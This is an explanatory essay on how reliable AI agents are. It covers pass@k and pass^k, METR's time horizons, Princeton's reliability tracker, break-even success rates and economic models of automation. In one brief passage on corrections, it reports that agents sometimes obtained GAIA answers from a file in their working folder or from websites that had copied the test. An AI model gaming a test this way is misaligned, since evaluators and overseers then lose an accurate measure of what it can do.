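# Reliability as a limit on what AI systems can do in practice, and how far error-checking can make up for it

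## What reliability means for an AI system

An AI system's reliability is how often it gets a task right when given the same task repeatedly. Reliability matters most for AI agents. An agent is a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text) connected to software that lets it act, for example by running code, searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Agents now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, but an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time it tries the same task with the same instructions.

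Repeated runs of the same task differ partly by design. A language model normally uses some randomness to choose each next word, and one different word early on can change the rest of the work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned this randomness off wherever a model allowed it, but results still varied from run to run. They attributed the remaining variation to factors such as numerical rounding and server load.

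### Capability and reliability

A system is capable of a task if it succeeds in at least some of its attempts, and reliable at the task if it succeeds nearly every time. A system that can do very little may still be reliable, like a pocket calculator, which almost never makes a mistake. A system that can do much more may be unreliable, like an agent that fixes a difficult bug on one attempt and breaks the program on the next.

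Rabanser and colleagues use reliability to mean more than a success rate. They also consider whether a system can handle a reworded instruction, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Consistency alone is not enough, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. It gets the maximum of 1 on one of their scores, which equals $(2s-1)^2$ for a task with success rate $s$. The plain success rate is a narrower measure, but calculations about errors and checks are based on it.

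Suppose a system solves a task in 7 of 10 runs, and assume for now that its true chance of success is 70% on every run, regardless of earlier results. In five attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all five fail is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. The chance that all five succeed is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k (read "pass hat k"). If s is the chance of success on one attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-s)^k$ and pass^k is $s^k$.

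*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the standard way of estimating pass@k, and the measure makes most sense for code. A programmer can generate five versions of a function, run unit tests on them (small programs that compare the function's output with the right answer) and keep a version that passes. Reaching 99.8% depends on having some way to recognise a correct version. Someone who can't tell the five answers apart and picks one at random has only a 70% chance of getting a correct one.

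In customer service, by contrast, a shop can't process a customer's refund five times and keep the best result. It may also get the same request from thousands of people, all of whom expect the right result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work in *τ-bench*, which tests agents with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction, using pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need the agent to be right every time.

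Seven successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The chance of five successes in a row would be 5% if the true rate were 55%, and 44% if it were 85%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also show that raising an observed rate to a power overstates pass^k on average. The unbiased method instead counts the groups of runs that contain only successes. Ten runs contain 252 different groups of five, and 21 of those contain only successes, which gives an estimate of about 8% for five successes in a row. If the rate were known to be 70%, the chance would be 17%.

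Averages over many tasks hide something else. Imagine two systems that both score 70% on a set of 100 tasks. System A has a 70% chance on each task. System B always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. Five attempts per task give A a pass@5 of 99.8% and a pass^5 of 17%, whereas B scores 70% on both. A single run per task can't tell A from B, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) objects that published results too often rest on a single run. (Some newer tests do better: *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, has 20 trials for each of its 507 tasks.)

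Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In the shop tasks that Yao and colleagues used, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task only about 25% of the time. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The model must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and failed almost every time on others. This is why Milletarì and Kundu compute the measure for each task before averaging across tasks.

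### Nines and steps

Engineers often count high reliability in nines: 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, 99.99% is four. Each further nine cuts the failures by a factor of ten. Ten thousand attempts produce 100 failures at two nines, ten at three and one at four. As a percentage the move from 99% to 99.9% looks like almost nothing, but whoever has to clear up after the failures sees nine-tenths of that work disappear. (The exact count is $-\log_{10}$ of the failure rate, which gives the 7-in-10 system about half a nine.)

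Reliability expressed as a number of nines only makes sense with a unit. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That is nine nines per flight hour, but the number would be different per journey or per landing.

High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. A tester would need roughly 3,000 runs in a row without a failure to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, that a system has reached three nines (99.9% reliability). Ten successes out of ten are weak evidence, because a system with a true success rate of 75% would get that result in about one of every eighteen sets of ten.

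For long tasks, the natural unit is the step, a piece of the task that the system can do rightly or wrongly. The per-step success rate, $p$, is the probability that the system does one step correctly before anything checks it. An agent handling a refund might take four steps: look up the order, confirm the customer's identity, read the policy and issue the payment. Dividing the same job into forty smaller steps would give a higher $p$, so the rate is meaningful only when we know what counts as a step. It must also be well above the success rate wanted for the whole task, because a long task has many steps that can go wrong.

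### How METR measures a time horizon

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so it helps to report a success rate together with a task length. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, does this with a measure called the time horizon. This is the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

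The measurement begins with a set of tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people seconds. A 56-minute task was to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

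METR then times paid professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe a later set of 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. For 29% of those tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

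Next the agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

$$\text{chance of success} = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The value of $\beta$ sets how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$ and natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to $h/(h+t)$, and an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of thirty minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

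Extrapolating the same curve would put the 99% horizon at 73 seconds, but this figure is too uncertain to rely on. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A time horizon is the amount of human labour that an agent can replace at a stated success rate, according to a note by one of the method's main authors (METR, 2026). People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that the agent can run unattended for two hours. The agent is usually several times faster than a person doing the same work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

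Time horizons are measured on tasks with clear instructions and a definite test of success, which most jobs lack, and the people timed for comparison are new to the material. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that agents can do what an employee does in a working day, or that they can do a particular share of jobs. The unfamiliarity matters because outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code when Kwa and colleagues tried out some of METR's own software problems. Horizons from different editions may also not be comparable, since METR's update of November 2026 added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

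A model that succeeds on 50% of attempts at tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on many of those tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

### The parts of a checking loop

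A system that isn't reliable enough by itself may still be good enough as part of a process that catches its errors. In such a checking loop, the system produces an output, and a checker inspects it and accepts or rejects it. If the output is rejected, the system either repairs it or starts over, and the result goes back to the checker.

The checker can be the same model reviewing its own work, another model, a program or a person. Anthropic describes the trade-offs. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Models can grade free text, but their grades vary and need to be calibrated against human grades. Human experts give the best judgments, but they are slow and expensive.

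Three rates describe how well an error-checking loop works. Suppose a proofreader checks a manuscript of 1,000 sentences, 100 of which contain a mistake. She marks 80 of the faulty sentences, so her detection rate is 80%. She also marks 18 of the 900 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 2%. The author then fixes 72 of the 80 real mistakes she marked, a repair rate of 90%. The printed book keeps 28 of the original mistakes, because the proofreader missed 20 and the author failed to fix 8. It also gains new mistakes if the author wrongly corrects any of the 18 sound sentences.

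Tests of AI systems produce many false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found faults in them, such as wrong answer keys, which cause a scorer to reject an agent that did the right thing. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 officially failed a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer did.

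### Independent and correlated errors

How much a second attempt or a second checker helps depends on whether its errors are independent of those of the first. Two coin tosses are independent because the first has no influence on the second, so the chance of two tails is a half times a half, or one quarter. But if a newspaper misprints a telephone number and two clerks copy it, both will write the same wrong number. A third clerk would too, and a supervisor who checks their copies against the same newspaper will find no mistake. The clerks' errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, in this case because they have a common cause.

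The 7-in-10 system fails on 30% of its runs. Two runs both fail 9% of the time if the failures are independent, and 30% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, because the second run then never succeeds where the first failed. In general, if the correlation between failures is $\rho$, the probability that both runs fail is $0.09 + 0.21\rho$.

Language models fall between these two cases. Retrying would have helped GPT-5 on the tasks where it was erratic, but not on the third where it always failed. Switching to a different model may not solve the problem. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Some of that correlation must come from long tasks being hard for every model, but whatever the cause, when one model fails a task, the next one probably will too.

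Anyone who wants to use such a system therefore needs to know how reliable it must be for the work and, if it falls short, whether checking and retrying can make up the difference.

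## Why some work needs near-perfect reliability and some does not

The reliability a job requires depends on how much a success is worth and how much damage a failure does. Some people argue that AI will not transform the economy until it is almost always right, while others reply that a cheap system can fail often and still be worth using. Each side is right about some jobs, because these stakes vary from job to job.

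### The break-even success rate

Suppose a firm lets an agent do a job and nobody checks the result. A success is worth $V$, a failure causes a loss of $L$, and each run costs $c$ either way. If we treat the whole job as one step with success rate $p$, the firm's average gain per run is $pV-(1-p)L-c$. That is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L+c}{V+L}$$

Take a job where a success is worth $100 and a run costs $1. The required success rate then depends only on the loss from a failure:

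| Loss from one failure | Break-even success rate | Failures per 10,000 runs at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | 9,900 |
| $100 | 50.5% | 4,950 |
| $1,000 | 91.0% | 900 |
| $10,000 | 99.0% | 98 |
| $1,000,000 | 99.99% | 1 |

Once the loss from a failure is much larger than the value of the job, every tenfold increase in that loss adds about one nine to the required reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time earns an average of $89 per run if a failure costs $100, but loses an average of $406 if a failure costs $10,000.

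The loss in this calculation is an average, which can mislead when a few failures cause most of the damage. If one failure in a thousand costs $10 million and the others cost nothing, the average loss per failure is $10,000. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million should want reliability far better than 99%. It would also need thousands of runs without a failure as evidence that the agent is that reliable.

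A firm can often reduce the loss from an agent's errors instead of improving the agent. If an agent deletes the wrong file, restoring it takes a few minutes when there is a backup, but without one the firm could lose perhaps a year's work. A spending limit caps what a purchasing agent can waste. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting requirements according to the use, with minimum scores for consistency and predictability before a customer-service agent leaves its pilot, and stricter safety rules for a coding agent's destructive operations.

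### Self-driving cars and the cost of each nine

Driving is the usual example of work that needs near-perfect reliability. It came up in the comments on *Why I take short timelines seriously*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how soon human-level AI might arrive. One commenter thought that language models, like self-driving cars, might prove very hard to get from 99% reliable to the 99.9999% needed for "actual productive work". Another asked why such a system wouldn't simply be highly skilled and unreliable. The reply was that reliability is part of driving skill, so a car that drives well 99% of the time and crashes fatally the other 1% isn't a skilled driver. The commenter who replied also wouldn't want to employ a software engineer who was excellent 99% of the time and failed in weird, inexplicable ways the rest of the time, because supervising that engineer would be stressful. The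 commenter concluded that AI would not get control of much, and so would not be transformative, until it became more reliable.

The comparison is right about cars. About one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, a far lower rate than the thread's figure of one fatal accident per million miles. If an average trip is ten miles, that is one death in ten million trips. A car that crashed fatally on 1% of its trips would be about 100,000 times as deadly.

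It is much less convincing about productive work in general. For a job worth $100, the break-even success rate reaches 99.9999% only when a failure costs about $99 million. Some work carries that much risk, but most office work doesn't. The unreliable engineer is a harder case, because the damage from a strange bug could range from a wasted afternoon to a stolen customer database.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks a lot of software needs near-perfect reliability, as self-driving cars do. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that casual programming with AI can tolerate mistakes, but a mistake in code that a company relies on can create a security hole and leak the personal data of millions of people. He called the potential harm from software "almost unbounded".

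Karpathy also described how long it takes to build reliability. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and around 2014 he took a ride in a car from Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, that went perfectly. He thought the product was close. He now calls the work a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine and every further nine takes the same amount of work. He said his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

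If each extra nine of reliability takes the same effort, as Karpathy says, then more nines are worth paying for when an agent does a job more often. Suppose a firm runs an agent 1,000 times on a job where each failure costs $10,000. Improving the agent from 90% to 99% reliability prevents 90 failures and saves about $900,000. The next nine saves about $90,000, and the one after that about $9,000. If each nine costs $50,000 to achieve, the firm should stop at 99.9%. If the agent does the same job a million times, the savings are a thousand times larger, and the firm should continue to 99.9999%. This helps AI developers, because one improvement to a model reaches every copy of it.

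Karpathy's rule is an impression from one project, not a measurement, and he wasn't sure whether the number of nines at Tesla was two or three. The rule also concerns work rather than time, so a field that puts in more work each year will get through its nines faster.

Patel raised two objections to the comparison. People say that self-driving took so long because cars must not make serious mistakes, and he noted that a human driver makes one only about every seven years. But a coding agent would get through the equivalent of seven years' work much faster, so even a very low error rate would soon produce a serious mistake. This objection ended up supporting Karpathy, who replied that important systems are very easy to break. Patel's other objection was that much of the decade was spent teaching cars to perceive the world and cope with unfamiliar situations, whereas language models already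 have a good deal of common sense. Using them in a new field might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced, because the models still had many gaps.

He also warned that driverless cars are less independent than they look. Companies have remote staff who help the cars, so "we haven't actually removed the person", he said, though he had no inside knowledge of how Waymo works. If he is right, the cars became good enough for public roads partly because somebody was available to help when they got stuck.

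In *self driving car bets*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that seeing self-driving take surprisingly long had tempered his AI timelines, but he still put the chance of "truly crazy stuff" within ten years at 30% or more. One of his reasons was that the people working on self-driving had doubted that progress would be fast, while the researchers he most respected in general AI did not.

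### When one bad part spoils the whole

A failure can be expensive even when the step that fails is cheap. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather on the day of the launch made one of them malfunction, a rubber seal called an O-ring. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around cases like this. A product takes $n$ tasks, and the worker on task $i$ has a quality $q_i$, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's part on average. Leaving aside machines and buildings, the expected output is

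$$nB\,(q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n)$$

where $B$ is the output per worker when everyone does their task perfectly.

Because the qualities multiply, a firm can't make up for poor work with more of it. Kremer gives the examples of chefs and quarterbacks, where two mediocre ones can't replace one good one. A mistake also destroys more value when the rest of the work is good. Suppose nine people each work at a quality of 0.99 and the tenth improves from 0.90 to 0.99. The product then keeps 90% of its value instead of 82%. If the other nine work at 0.80, the same improvement raises the figure only from 12% to 13%. Kremer used this to explain why firms tend to hire people of similar skill. By the same reasoning, the firms with the best staff have the most to lose from a careless AI agent.

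*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to automation and assumes that workers can shift their time to the tasks that have not been automated. Automating one task then changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so a firm may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve gradually. Workers' pay can rise when only part of the job is automated, because the remaining human tasks limit the output of the whole job and become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor making a similar point in 2015.

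The argument so far supports the demand for near-perfect AI, but Kremer also considered production in stages, where workers can spot a faulty item and stop working on it. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. Because a mistake wastes more work the later it happens, the best workers in this version of the model do the last stages. Less reliable workers can do the early stages, such as preparing a canvas or, for an AI agent, writing a first draft.

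Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, go further and show that the O-ring logic can favour a system that usually fails. In their model an AI carries out several steps in a row and a person checks only the last result. If it is wrong, the AI does the whole chain again. One of their examples has three steps, and it is easiest to follow if we read the units of time as minutes:

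- The first step takes a person 25 minutes. The AI gets it right 95% of the time, but checking that step by itself would also take 25 minutes.
- The second step takes a person 6 minutes. The AI gets it right only 30% of the time, and a check takes 3.5 minutes.
- The third step takes a person 8 minutes. The AI gets it right 90% of the time, and a check takes 4 minutes.

If the firm considers each step separately, a person should do the first two steps and the AI the third, an arrangement that takes 35.4 minutes of human time on average. If the AI does all three, including one it gets wrong 70% of the time, it succeeds on only about 26% of attempts and so needs about four. But the person spends only 4 minutes per attempt, checking the final result, so the average total is 15.6 minutes, the least of any arrangement.

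This result depends on the generous assumption that the person always recognises a wrong result and that a failed attempt wastes only time. If she accepted even one in twenty of the wrong results, about one in eight of the results she accepted would be wrong. That error rate might be tolerable for a report that a colleague will read critically, but not for a payment.

Demirer and colleagues also find that better AI may change little until it is good enough for a longer chain to pay, at which point a firm reorganises its work all at once. An improvement from 90% to 95% might therefore go unnoticed in one business and transform another. (The working paper *Workflows and Automation* finds a similar pattern for a different reason: workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at the rest.)

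### People make mistakes too

Employers get valuable work from people who make mistakes, so perfection can't be the standard for AI. Before the pandemic, airlines flew about 40 million flights a year, and a handful ended in a fatal crash. Pilots make mistakes far more often than that. Flying is safe because a second pilot, checklists, air traffic controllers and cockpit alarms catch most errors in time to correct them. Offices also check for errors, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments or having a colleague read a contract before it goes out.

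Some of what looks like human reliability comes from the systems around people. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one death per 100 million miles works out at one fatal decision in ten billion. That figure describes the whole traffic system, not the driver. Drivers drift out of their lanes and brake too late, and usually nothing happens because the road has a hard shoulder or another driver swerves.

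*READY or Not* (2026), a paper about using agents in companies, applies the same idea to AI. It measures the success rate of an agent together with an oversight policy, and counts the cost of both the agent and the people who review or correct its work. By this measure, the same agent can be reliable enough in one company and not in another.

Where a person would otherwise do the job, the agent has to be better value than that person. Let $h$ be the person's success rate and $w$ the cost of their labour, and suppose that a failure does the same damage whoever causes it. The agent is the better choice when

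$$p > h-\frac{w-c}{V+L}$$

Suppose the person succeeds 99.9% of the time and costs $31, while the agent costs $1 and a success is worth $100 as before. If a failure costs $100, the agent needs to succeed 84.9% of the time to be the better choice. If a failure costs $10,000, the agent needs to succeed 99.6% of the time, because the $30 saving makes up for far fewer failures. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) derives a threshold of the same form for choosing between an agent and an ordinary chatbot, with the agent's savings in time and effort divided by the cost of a failure.

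Both thresholds are higher than the ones in the table, because a firm with a good employee has more to lose by switching to AI. The table applies to work that nobody would otherwise do, such as reading all of a company's old contracts for a clause that might matter. Unreliable AI is easiest to justify for this kind of work, because the alternative is to leave it undone.

Human workplaces show that work can be organised around errors, but they developed their safeguards over many years for the mistakes people tend to make and the speed at which people make them. An accountant's supervisor knows to look for swapped digits but may not think to check whether an invoice is real. An agent that does a hundred times as much work at the same error rate also produces a hundred times as many errors for the supervisor to find. And if a thousand copies of one model replace a thousand clerks, they may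 all make the same mistake. Someone therefore still has to reorganise the work for AI, and human review costs money.

### Work that tolerates many failures

When a failure does no harm beyond the cost of the attempt, the break-even formula reduces to $p > c/V$, and a very low success rate can be enough. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, express the same condition as a price. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a correct answer takes $1/p$ attempts and costs $c/p$ on average. They compare this price with what a human expert would charge for the same answer. A model that charges 10 cents per attempt and is right one time in ten costs a dollar per correct answer. An expert who charges $50 and is always right costs fifty times as much.

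But somebody has to find the correct answer among the ten, and Erol and colleagues leave that cost out of the price. If checking each attempt takes $20 of an expert's time, the price rises from $1 to $201, and the firm would have done better to hire the expert to do the job. If a program can check the answers for almost nothing, the price stays close to $1. Solving a hard Sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Much of programming and some of mathematics are also easier to check than to do, as is finding the password that opens a file.

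Searching also tolerates failure when the searcher can judge the results. A chemist who asks for ten candidate materials and finds one good one has done well, provided that testing the other nine is cheap. Drafting is similar, because a writer can delete a bad paragraph in seconds. But some errors in a draft are hard to see, and a lawyer who files a brief that cites an invented court case has a much bigger problem. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that argues for the importance of reliability, counts top law firms among those that AI mistakes have embarrassed. A task tolerates failure when its failures are easy to see and have minor consequences, which is true of some drafting tasks and not others.

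Near-perfect reliability matters most where a failure does serious damage, is hard to reverse and is hard to notice in time, as in driving, surgery, large payments and software that many people depend on. Failures are more tolerable in drafts, suggestions, searches and problems whose answers are easy to check. Much ordinary work falls between these groups, and the reliability it needs depends on whether the employer can limit the damage or catch the errors at a reasonable cost.

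### What "transformative" means

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "transformative" to mean different things. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter who compared AI with cars meant systems that people trust to run things without close supervision, which need high reliability almost by definition. Someone replying in the same thread meant automating a large share of the economy. They proposed putting robots where people aren't, such as closed shops, fenced-off parts of factories and mines without human workers, and guessed, without giving a calculation, that this could automate 25% to 50% of the world economy. Failures can still do serious damage where no people are present. Another comment gave the example of a robot that wrecks itself and the surrounding equipment 1% of the time, and so destroys more than it produces.

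*AI's Reliability Gap* uses a third standard, the effect on national productivity and employment. It argues that unreliability is a large part of why this effect has been so small, while accepting that firms also need time to reorganise around a new technology. Either explanation would account for a small effect at first, so the small effect so far doesn't show which one matters more.

Economists who study long-run growth apply an even stricter standard. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest task limits total output. In their preliminary results, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has in the past. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks. A reply on the blog Bayesian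 Investor, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

These models are about tasks that machines don't do, whatever the reason. People may still do some tasks because machines are unreliable, but also because of the law, customers' preferences or the lack of a suitable robot. We therefore can't use the models to work out how many nines of reliability AI needs. They do show that AI could take over many tasks and make some companies very rich while national growth hardly changed, and whether that counts as transformative depends on the definition.

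AI could also transform the world by doing harm, which may take less reliability than doing good. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A bank's defences have to work every time, because an attacker who can try again after each failure needs to succeed only once.

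## How reliable current AI agents are

Most of the evidence on how reliable agents are comes from two groups, whose results seem to disagree. Researchers at Princeton University find that agents have become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. METR finds that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are getting longer about as fast as the tasks they complete 50% of the time.

### How the Princeton group scores reliability

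Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. Each agent attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had no known faults.

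Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, whether it takes the same actions in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. The score for outcomes is $(2s-1)^2$, where $s$ is the success rate over the five runs. An agent that approves the same valid refund in three runs out of five scores 0.04, and one that approves it in four scores 0.36. The score for time and money is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average standard deviation divided by the mean, so an agent whose use of time and money typically varies by 20% scores 0.82.

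The researchers measured robustness by disturbing the agent's work and dividing its new accuracy by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of dates and data, and had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every instruction.

Predictability is about whether an agent knows when it is likely to be wrong. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and its score was

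$$1-\text{average of }(c-y)^2$$

where $c$ is the confidence as a fraction and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose two agents both succeed 70% of the time. One says 70% after every task and scores 0.79. Its confidence is right on average (good calibration), but gives no clue about which answers to check (poor discrimination). The other says 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and scores 0.97.

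To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check the records of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. They multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracted the result from 1 to get the safety score. They left this score out of their overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three. Averaging safety in would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

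### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that publishes the scores, the newest models tested were all noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

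The size of this gap depends on how we compare the two scales. The least reliable agent on the tracker scores 0.69 for reliability and is accurate 17% of the time, while the most reliable scores 0.87 and is accurate 75% of the time. Reliability differs by only 0.18, compared with 58 percentage points for accuracy, but it also had much less room to rise. The more reliable agent is 70% closer to perfect accuracy and 58% closer to perfect reliability than the other. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate.

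About three-quarters of the difference in reliability between those two agents comes from predictability, which is 0.43 for one and 0.84 for the other. Their robustness is nearly the same, at 0.92 and 0.94. A single reliability score doesn't show which aspects of reliability differ between agents.

Larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run. An agent that fails every time also counts as consistent, which helps explain why the tracker's least accurate agent, with 17% accuracy, has the fifth-highest score for consistent outcomes.

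Agents cope with broken tools better than with reworded instructions. Twelve of the 15 agents score at least 0.95 when tools fail, but only two do when the instructions are reworded. One likely reason is that a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while an agent that misreads an instruction gets no such signal. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search and build on the misunderstanding. Newer models may still have this problem. Based on users' impressions rather than measurements, the blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

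Agents are also poor at telling which of their answers are wrong. One measure is how often an agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The tracker's agents score between 54% and 75%, and the agent with the highest task accuracy scores 54%. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A firm that wanted people to review only the doubtful cases would get little help from asking the agent to identify them.

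The safety results are better. Recent models break far fewer rules, and most violations are minor or moderate. The most common violation is still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Corrections and doubts

The Princeton group has corrected its work since the first version came out in February 2026. Its original formula for consistent outcomes gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs agreed, so the overall score was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported scores from 30% to 75% on that basis. The corrected scores on the tracker run from 0.55 to 0.87, but they are on a different scale, so the rise doesn't mean that agents improved.

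The researchers also found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers from a file in their working folder or from websites that had copied the test. Princeton has fixed both problems. The airline test still has only 26 tasks, so one task changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. The researchers also tried only one set of supporting software for each test.

In the same post, Rabanser and colleagues explain how their conclusion could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running the experiments. Accuracy might also become so high that how agents fail no longer matters. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they think this would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that. Many jobs don't need accuracy that high. If a success is worth $100 and a failure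 costs $1,000, for example, an agent breaks even at about 91%.

Their last caveat is that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their February data continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think, like Karpathy, that each further nine of reliability will be about as hard as the last. They have no more direct evidence than he does.

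### METR's horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons show how much shorter an agent's tasks must be when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's 80% time horizon for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | at least 5.2 |

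From the first row of the table to the last, the 80% horizon grew about sevenfold and the 50% horizon at least sevenfold, but the growth was uneven. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, a few months later, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026, was then about seven times that of Opus 4.5. Comparing only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could therefore give the false impression that reliability had stalled. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates, which it has not measured, to follow a similar trend.

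The comparison is rough because the first two models were tested on an older version of the test. METR (2026) later expanded it, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It still has too few long tasks to measure the best models well, so METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses.

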